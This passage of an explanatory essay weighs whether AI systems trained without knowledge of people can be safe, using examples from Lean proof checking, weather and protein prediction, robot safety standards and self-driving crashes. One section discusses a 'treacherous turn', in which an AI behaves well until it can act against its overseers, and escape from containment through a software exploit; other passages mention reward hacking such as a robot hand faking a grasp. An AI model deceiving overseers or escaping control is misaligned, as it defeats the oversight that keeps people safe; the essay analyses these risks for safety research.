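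That may be changing. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London in 2026. The investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, without pre-training or imitating people. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Adshead 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

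By September, Ineffable had not shown a system that anyone could compare with a general language model, and the news about it was still about money and recruitment. It had just hired six researchers and executives, four of them former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's. Three of those four had worked with him on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a second company with a similar aim, Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported in July that Sutton wanted to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Sequoia Capital's podcast page about the company, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, describes agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us".

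Both companies expect learning from experience to produce more capable systems, and neither has presented it as a way to keep AI ignorant of people. Huang and Lin hope that Silver's system will rediscover language, science and technology. An agent that develops language needs a person or another agent to communicate with, and could learn a lot about how minds work in the process.

Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, also argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. If they are right, Kumar and Garrabrant's generated worlds may not be enough to produce a broadly capable system. Such a system would have to keep learning in the real world, where it would meet people and soon learn about them, even though its training started without human data.

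### How long ignorance would last

Shah thought that ignorance of people could protect against a system somewhat more intelligent than humans. He was worried about a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its overseers. To succeed, the system would have to predict what they would notice and how they would respond, and a system that had only studied science would probably fail.

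Shah was much more worried about systems far more intelligent than people. If such a system had goals, it would probably want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including the people in it. It might learn about them very quickly and then carry out the treacherous turn that its ignorance had prevented. If people had overseen the system throughout, Shah thought there was at least some hope that it had learned to do what they wanted.

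The filtering experiments give some idea of how little time this might take. In *Deep Ignorance*, each attempt to restore the missing knowledge lasted about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtering withstood this training, but a system with access to a data centre could train itself, or a successor, for far longer on far more text. It might not even need to train if it could look up the missing information and use it immediately, as the filtered models used the abstracts.

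Shah's argument depends on the system having goals that reach beyond its task and some way to pursue them. A myopic system that answers one engineering question at a time would have no reason to gather information about people, however intelligent it was. A contained system might have a reason to gather that information but no access to it. Ignorance could also help with containment, because a system that doesn't understand its guards would struggle to talk them into releasing it. But ignorance would do little to stop a system that could escape by technical means, such as exploiting a software weakness like the one OpenAI's agent used to enter the Medicare portal.

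Garrabrant wanted people to rely on blind systems only temporarily. He hoped they might be useful for long enough to develop technology that made a safer approach practical. He and Shah agreed that this would postpone the problem of giving AI human values, which Shah was willing to do. Developers would have to stop making the system more capable before it could learn about people by itself, and nobody knows how to identify that point in advance.

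## Tasks that can be done safely without a model of people

A blind system cannot notice that it is about to hurt someone, so its safety has to come from the task and from the arrangements around it. Kumar and Garrabrant, Hubinger, and Klassen and colleagues each identified part of what makes a task suitable. None of them listed the following four conditions together, but their arguments combine into them:

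1. A developer can state the task without referring to people.
2. Something other than human approval can check the output.
3. The system's own actions cannot reach people.
4. Someone who understands people decides how to use the result.

The rule about stating the task comes from Kumar and Garrabrant, who wanted people to turn useful work into well-specified, "human-independent" problems, such as theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom). Mechanics determines whether a bridge design will carry 40 tonnes and sag less than five centimetres, but if a developer asks for a bridge that pedestrians will enjoy, the system has to find out what pedestrians enjoy.

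A system kept ignorant of its reviewers still needs a check other than their approval. This follows from the argument about audits, and from the robot hand that learned to fake a grasp without knowing that anyone was watching.

The careless robot in Klassen's kitchen example hurt someone just by taking the shortest route, which shows why the system's actions must not reach people. A system that only outputs a proof or a list of coordinates can't hurt anyone this way because it doesn't move. Hubinger wanted to keep STEM AI inside a sandbox for a related reason, although his sandbox limits what the system reasons about as well as what it can do.

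The last condition addresses a question that Kumar and Garrabrant left open. They doubted that access to a superintelligent system without human values would be enough to bring about a good future. Somebody also has to connect the system's results to what people need.

### Mathematics and the proof checker

A theorem about prime numbers does not involve people, and a computer can check its proof. The most widely used tool for this is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof usually has too many steps to check by hand.

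Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean it looks like this:

∀ a b : ℕ, Even a → Even b → Even (a + b)

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ is the set of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the arrows mean "implies". Lean defines an even number as some number added to itself. So if a = k + k and b = m + m, a proof has to produce a number that gives a + b when added to itself. That number is k + m, and the proof must also show that (k + m) + (k + m) equals (k + k) + (m + m).

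A small program called the kernel does nothing but check that each of these pieces follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Larger programs called tactics help construct proofs, but the kernel checks everything they construct, so a faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass.

A tired referee might accept a step because the author calls it obvious, or because the rest of the paper is good. Lean's kernel has no rule for accepting a step for either reason. An AI could fill its code with comments that flatter the reader, but Lean would remove them before the kernel checked the proof.

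This differs from the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, where the system has no information about the check. Lean's rules are public, and an AI can practise against the kernel as often as it likes. But practising does little harm, because invalid proofs should almost never pass unless the AI finds a bug, however much it knows about the kernel.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard acknowledges in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and that it could have more. The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, so that a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in every one of them.

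The biggest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open for more than 150 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

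*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers confirmed the proof of the hypothesis within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and several proof checkers accepted the result, so nobody had to understand the argument or find it convincing. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false result, provided that standard set theory is sound.

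Most AI mathematics has had much less scrutiny. When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, about 45% came with some Lean code, so most still depended on people reading them. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. Such papers appear faster than people can read them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

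### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can check that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the statement someone had in mind. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. The real theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

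People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the false version. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof passes every check. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warn about statements that are true only because their assumptions can never hold. For example, it is easy to prove that every prime divisible by four is the sum of two cubes, since no prime is divisible by four, but the proof establishes nothing about cubes.

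A theorem's name doesn't guarantee what was proved either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write a complicated statement, call it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. If an AI writes both the statement and the proof, and its developers reward it whenever Lean accepts them, training could favour easy statements with impressive names, which would mislead the developers even if the AI had no model of them.

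Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October papers that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the papers and code matched. One paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. People still have to check the written argument for the conjecture itself.

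In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with a Lean proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) notes that the papers also claim there are infinitely many counterexamples. Torres also describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations. The theorem stands, but they found that the written proof does not correspond to the one Lean checked.

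The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Checking a statement can be much harder when the library lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

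The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a division of labour for untrusted proofs, including any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement but no proof. The AI then submits its proof, and a tool called comparator confirms that the statement has not changed, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the checkers accept it. People still have to get the challenge right, but they may have to read only a few lines instead of millions.

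The tool also runs the AI's code in a sealed environment, because Lean code can carry out arbitrary actions on the computer that compiles it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete all his files. Restricting a system to mathematics therefore keeps it away from people only if someone also contains it.

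None of this shows that a blind system could have found these proofs. Claude is a general language model, and it is still an open question whether systems without human data can compete with such models. But the kernel checks a proof the same way whichever kind of system produced it.

### Checks that come from nature

Few subjects have a proof checker, but in some sciences a measurement can check an answer. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A developer can ask a system to predict the shape from the chain without mentioning people, and laboratories can check the prediction by measuring the shape.

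Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested such predictions every two years. The organisers collect chains whose shapes laboratories have determined, or are about to, but have not published. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the measurements. Neither the teams nor their programs can tune a prediction to an answer that nobody has released. One of the main scores is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

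where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position once the two shapes are lined up. P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within two, four and eight ångströms. A prediction with 70%, 90%, 98% and 100% would score 89.5. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4, far ahead of every other team.

Most of the predictions can't be checked against a measured structure. DeepMind and its partners have published more than 200 million predicted structures, while laboratories have measured only a few hundred thousand. For most proteins, users have to rely on the program's own confidence estimate, which is usually a good guide but is sometimes high for a shape that turns out to be wrong. A drug company that cares about a particular protein still has reason to measure its structure.

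A protein structure predictor can predict the structures of human proteins, so it is not blind to people in the strictest sense. But its knowledge of human bodies is only molecular, so the system cannot tell where anyone is standing, let alone what they believe.

Weather forecasts can be checked more thoroughly, because each one can eventually be compared with the actual weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on about four decades of past weather and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It beat the leading conventional model on about 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy. The European weather centre, which runs that conventional model, has also run its own AI model in its regular service since 2025.

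People do leave traces in the data. Many measurements come from airliners, for instance, and the number of these measurements fell sharply when flights stopped in 2020. A forecasting system could learn something about travel from this, but very little that would help it influence anyone. A more practical concern is that the worst storms, which matter most, are rare, so a system with an excellent record on ordinary days can have very little record of forecasting them.

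Forecasting also shows why a person has to decide what to do with a result. A system can predict that 100 millimetres of rain will fall on a town overnight, but whether to wake the residents at three in the morning depends on how many would leave, which roads they would take, and whether they would ignore the next warning if this one proved unnecessary. The system needs to know these things only if it is also asked to write the warning.

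### Robots behind fences

Unlike mathematics and forecasting, which produce information, industrial robots act on the physical world with great force. Factories have used these robots since the 1960s with almost no knowledge of people built into them. A welding robot in a car plant follows a programmed path, and engineers can test its welds by pulling them apart. The robot needs no information about people because a fence keeps them away.

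The international standard for these machines is ISO 10218. One part covers the robot itself, and the other covers the complete installation, including the fence, gates and controls. Opening a gate has to stop the dangerous movement. If there is a light beam instead of a gate, engineers have to place it far enough away for the robot to stop before anyone reaches it. A related standard gives the basic formula

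S = K × T + C

where S is the minimum distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time the whole system takes to stop, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach before the beam detects them. For a walking person, K is 1.6 metres per second. If the robot takes half a second to stop, the beam must be at least 0.8 metres away, plus the allowance.

The robot contains no estimate of walking speed. The standard sets the beam's distance using measurements of how people move, so the beam's position already accounts for walking speed.

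This arrangement fails when someone is inside the fence while the robot is running. The robot can detect a person in its path only as unexpected resistance, if at all. In November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets at a produce distribution centre in South Korea gripped a technician who was checking its sensor and crushed him against a conveyor belt. He died in hospital. Early reports suggested that the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box.

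Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 2017. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these accidents happened during maintenance. A fence can't keep everyone out all the time, because somebody has to repair and program the robot.

Engineers have added rules for occasions when a technician has to work close to a moving robot. The technician normally switches the robot to a manual mode that limits it to 250 millimetres per second, and holds a three-position switch that lets it move only while the switch is in the middle position. The robot stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. This small piece of psychology is again built into the equipment around the robot.

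### Robots that touch people

Collaborative robots, or "cobots", work around people without a fence. One way to make them safe is to limit how hard they can hit or squeeze someone. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set limits for each region of the body, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated its contents. The table gives some of the 2016 values. Forces are in newtons (N), and ten newtons is roughly the weight of a one-kilogram object.

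| Body region | Force when trapped | Pressure when trapped | Force in a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No contact allowed |
| Chest, at the breastbone | 140 N | 120 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 140 N | 190 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Thigh | 220 N | 250 N/cm² | 440 N |

A robot must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. If it presses on someone's breastbone with 140 newtons through a flat pad of two square centimetres, the pressure is 70 newtons per square centimetre, which is acceptable. The same force through an edge of one square centimetre produces 140 newtons per square centimetre, which is too much. The pressure limits come from experiments in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt.

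Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring:

v = F / √(μk), with μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Here v is the highest safe speed in metres per second, F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body region, m_H is the effective mass of that region, and m_R is the effective mass of the robot. For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. A robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms could move at about 0.54 metres per second. If it could hit only a hand, which is stiffer but has a mass of just 0.6 kilograms, it could move at about 1.35 metres per second.

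This is detailed knowledge of bodies that includes nothing about minds. The robot doesn't need a model of whether a worker has seen it or wrongly believes it has finished, because a collision within the limits should not injure a healthy adult either way. A crane controller that modelled only bodies would work on the same principle, but few cranes could keep a collision within those limits.

The limits are based on data from healthy adults, so they may not suit a child or a frail patient. They also assume blunt contact. A robot that moves slowly enough to touch a bare arm safely may still be dangerous if it is holding a knife. For this reason, the 2025 standard refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots. Someone has to assess the whole job, including the tool and the people likely to be nearby.

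### A safe task with a dangerous product

A system can work safely and still produce something dangerous. Suppose a blind system, working entirely inside a sandbox on a task that refers only to numbers, discovers a fast way to factor very large numbers, with a proof that Lean accepts. Much of the encryption that protects bank accounts and private messages depends on factoring being slow. Publishing the proof would let criminals read those messages unless companies first had time to change their encryption.

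In 2021, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, deliberately flipped a sign in the way that Kumar and Garrabrant worried could happen by accident. They were preparing a talk about the misuse of their technology. Their program designed possible drugs and marked down any that looked toxic, and they changed it to favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules and published a warning.

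The outcome depended on the people using the program. Knowing nothing about people would not have made the program safer, because the danger didn't depend on it deceiving or outwitting anyone. The person in charge needs good intentions as well as an understanding of people, since a poisoner can understand people too. Preferably, someone else should also have the power to overrule that person. Even well-meaning people might choose badly in the case Hubinger worries about, where STEM AI makes powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

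The decision also becomes harder as the systems improve. An expert who spent one working day on the possible uses of each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about three years. A developer who wanted to go faster would probably ask an AI for help, and that AI would need a model of people to judge what people might do with a discovery.

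## Tasks that become dangerous without a model of people

Driving on public roads fails three of the four conditions for doing a task safely without a model of people. Nobody can state the task without mentioning other road users, the car's own movements can injure them, and no person reviews each manoeuvre before the car makes it. Driving meets the fourth condition because crash records provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but that check comes too late to protect the people in the crashes.

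### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

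| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along that lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
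| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The system planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked and the system registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not warn her when it began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

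The system predicted movement partly by assigning goals. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, because its design did not account for people who cross elsewhere. It could still have predicted the crossing from the woman's movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

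The missing layer was behaviour, but this case is awkward for critics of blind systems because a program with no information about people, which assumed only that moving things keep moving, would probably have predicted her path better. Uber's system had a partial model of behaviour, in which people cross at crosswalks and anything in a lane follows the traffic. As with the kitchen robot that assumed the person could see everything, a wrong model did at least as much damage as no model would have done.

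There was enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from where it hit her, travelling at 20 metres per second. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and needed 1.4 seconds to build up to that. Its stopping distance was therefore

(20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6) + 15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26 + 16 = 42 metres

The first part is the distance covered while the braking builds up, and the second is the distance covered at full braking from the remaining speed of 15.1 metres per second.

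After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to treat crossing anywhere as a possible goal for a pedestrian, and to brake at once in an emergency. In a simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman at 88 metres and stopped in time. Uber tested these changes together, so the simulation doesn't show whether better tracking would have been enough without the new model of pedestrians.

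The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber had trained them for it with motorised dummies. The company therefore knew that pedestrians do this, but relied on the operator to act on that knowledge. It had also cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Relying on a lone operator reflected a poor model of the operator, since people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention.

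### The San Francisco collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

The woman stepped into the crosswalk against the signal 7.9 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived, and more than doubled its speed while she was still crossing in front of it. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. By 4.8 seconds before impact, the taxi's forecasts for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either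 would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other.

The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. She landed in front of the taxi 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when immediate braking could still have avoided contact. The taxi sent its braking command about half a second after she landed, in response to an unidentified object on the road, and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

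Investigators disagree about how much a driver should be expected to anticipate. The engineering firm Exponent, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, because people take more than a second to react. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a pedestrian stranded in traffic was already a warning, and that California law required the taxi to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Exponent counts reaction time from when the Nissan hit her, so its estimate doesn't address Koopman's point about the seconds before. A driver who had slowed down when she stopped would have had more time to react.

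The next failure was at the most basic layer, knowledge of where a body is. When the taxi detected the impact, its software looked up the last tracked position of whatever it had hit. The laser sensors had been able to detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error also wrongly indicated that the taxi was not yet in the outermost lane. The taxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second and then drove on with the woman underneath.

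A side camera showed her legs throughout. The taxi stopped again only because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Exponent found that the taxi's failure to keep classifying the woman as a pedestrian did not affect its decision to pull over, because the software treated everything except large objects and motor vehicles as a possible person. The taxi was already programmed to treat a collision with a person as serious, but it had the wrong location for her.

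A simple rule to stay still after a collision until someone has checked could have prevented the dragging without any model of people. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and could see that it had hit someone, but by then it was already moving. However, the rule could also endanger people, because a stationary car can block an ambulance. Cruise's taxis had already obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, and the company explained in a recall filing with the road safety regulator NHTSA that its cars often pull over after a collision to get out of traffic. Whoever sets the rule has to weigh one danger against the other.

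### Driverless cars in 2026

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, relies heavily on models of people. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a presentation by the company's head of machine-learning platforms, lists predictions about other road users among the outputs of Waymo's main model. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company uses both fast and slow AI reasoning to make these predictions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a realistic simulator for training the driving software.

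Waymo assesses its cars against another model of how a careful and competent person avoids crashes, which it developed with the Dutch university TU Delft (Waymo, 2026). A benchmark like this could help with disputes like the one over Cruise, where investigators compared the taxi with different ideas of a good driver.

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares how many crashes they had with how many it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

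| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crashes involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crashes that follow an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |

Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent. The human figures in the table include an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63, and the reduction would still be 89%. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to city roads the company has already mapped, so the figures don't show how the cars would perform elsewhere.

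They also don't show how much of the improvement comes from predicting people. Waymo's cars can look in every direction at once and never drive drunk or tired. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to compare crash rates with and without the predictions, and switching them off would be safe only in a simulator.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because a child may run into the road from somewhere the driver can't see. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo's self-driving cars passing stopped buses. In one of them, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. According to Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, the district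 asked the company to stop driving at the times when students usually get on and off buses.

Waymo said it had finished installing a fix by 17 November 2025. A year later, The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reported that the regulator was investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The fault may be in how the cars recognise the signal rather than in how they predict children. But the signal is there to protect children whom no sensor can see, so a car that misses it needs another way to predict that they might be there.

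### Working alongside people

A robot that shares a task with a person has to coordinate with them as well as keep clear of them. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI agent can learn to coordinate with people by practising with copies of itself. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver.

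In a cooking game, agents trained only with copies of themselves scored well with those copies and much worse with people. In one kitchen, they learned to use only one of the two pots. When a person started filling the other, the agent stood waiting for the soup it expected. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents had settled on one direction of travel for each part of the task, and they kept bumping into people coming the other way until those people gave up. Agents trained with a fairly crude model that imitated recorded human games generally did better with people and could either lead or give way.

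Practising against itself prepared AlphaZero for other opponents because chess is a contest, and a strategy that is optimal against a perfect opponent can't do worse against a weaker one. This guarantee doesn't hold for cooperation. Suppose two walkers meet in a corridor and score a point if both keep left or both keep right. Two copies of an agent that always keeps left score every time, but the same agent scores only half the time with people who choose a side at random.

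Later research weakens the conclusion that an agent needs data about people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with many different AI partners, including half-trained ones that played badly. When paired with people, it scored higher than agents trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that many of the original failures arose because agents met situations they had never practised, and that their partners' habits had little to do with it.

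*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents with a single kind of partner on a vast range of generated kitchens. These agents worked better with real people than agents trained by the comparison methods. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's suggestion to train in generated worlds, at least for simple shared tasks, although such agents may also learn to model others in general, as in hide-and-seek.

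### Household robots

A bucket holding ten centimetres of water is harmless to most adults, but a toddler can fall in head first and drown. To recognise the danger of leaving the bucket on the bathroom floor, a cleaning robot needs to represent that small children explore and that a child who falls in and cannot climb out can drown.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests how well AI models that could control robots judge whether actions are acceptable. Some of its situations are drawn from hospital reports of real injuries. The researchers also gave the models a "constitution", or written set of rules for robots. The highest rate of agreement with human judgements was 84.3%, achieved with rules that an AI had helped write.

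*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* introduced a second version later that year. This version uses accounts of injuries to create realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous, and a model has to notice the change and decide when to step in. It also tests practical limits, such as whether a box is too heavy to lift. One of the paper's examples of common sense is that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. Handing the same cup to an adult who had asked for it would be helpful, so a rule about cups and temperatures alone would not be enough.

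A robot may know about a danger and still fail to avoid it. *SafeAgentBench*, first published in 2024, gave language-model agents dangerous household tasks in a simulated home. Even the most cautious agent refused only about 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Those models are now old, but all had learned from human text, so a lack of information about people is unlikely to explain the result.

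Household work can also depend on what people believe, as with the wet-floor sign in Klassen and colleagues' kitchen example. They also mention surprise parties, where revealing the truth is the harm. A robot could spoil the party without lying or injuring anyone, by asking the guest of honour where to put 30 chairs.

### Designing molecules and organisms

A program that designs drugs searches for molecules likely to have a particular effect in the body. If it scores them on that effect alone, nothing in the score rules out poisons. Terfenadine, a popular allergy drug, worked as intended, but at high concentrations it could disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally. The liver normally broke it down quickly, but certain antibiotics and antifungal drugs prevented this. Its manufacturer withdrew it from the US market in the late 1990s.

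A generator that can't recognize harm could propose many more drugs like it, so developers add a model that predicts toxicity and use it to mark down candidates that look harmful. This is a model of human bodies at the level of chemistry. But people can also use it to seek out toxic candidates, as Fabio Urbina and colleagues warned in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), a paper from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals.

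One alternative is to leave toxicity out of the generator and have a separate system screen its proposals. The generator would then have no toxicity term to reverse, and the screen would be closer to an independent audit. However, the generator would waste effort on candidates that the screen rejects, and anyone who controlled both systems could still pick the most toxic candidates instead of the least toxic. This arrangement therefore protects much better against an accidental sign change in the generator than against deliberate misuse.

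The Arc Institute in California and its partners trained Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. They deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. In their tests, the model predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly and was little help in judging how mutations would affect the viruses' proteins. It still did well on many other tasks, including judging which variants of a human gene linked to breast cancer are harmful.

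The exclusion therefore left much of the model's knowledge of human biology in place but removed knowledge of viruses that infect humans. This makes the model less useful for designing a dangerous virus, but also for recognising one or anticipating how it will change. The developers accepted that loss, and other safeguards have to make up for it, such as the checks many companies carry out before manufacturing DNA to order. Because anyone can download Evo 2, someone could also try to restore the missing knowledge by retraining it, as with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

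### Tasks that are about people

Some tasks cannot be stated without referring to people. Kumar and Garrabrant's transit system is an example, because a transit network is good only if it takes people where they want to go.

Medical advice depends on how patients behave and what they want, as well as on their bodies. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 7% of women who rely on the contraceptive pill become pregnant within a year, compared with about 0.3% of those who take it perfectly. The rate for a contraceptive implant, which doesn't require women to remember anything, is about 0.1%. For 1,000 women, a system that modeled only bodies would predict 3 pregnancies with the pill and 1 with the implant, and might rate the two as nearly equal. The actual numbers would be about 70 and 1. Even a system that predicted this correctly would need to find out what a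 particular patient wants before choosing for her. A woman who hopes to have a child next year may prefer a method that she can stop by herself.

People also respond to policies. In 1989, Mexico City began banning most cars from the road for one weekday each week, depending on the last digit of the number plate. If people changed nothing else, this would remove about a fifth of these cars from the road each weekday. In *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (2008), the economist Lucas Davis found no evidence that the air became cleaner. He did find evidence that there were more cars and that more of them were old and polluting, which suggests that some households bought a second car to use on the banned day.

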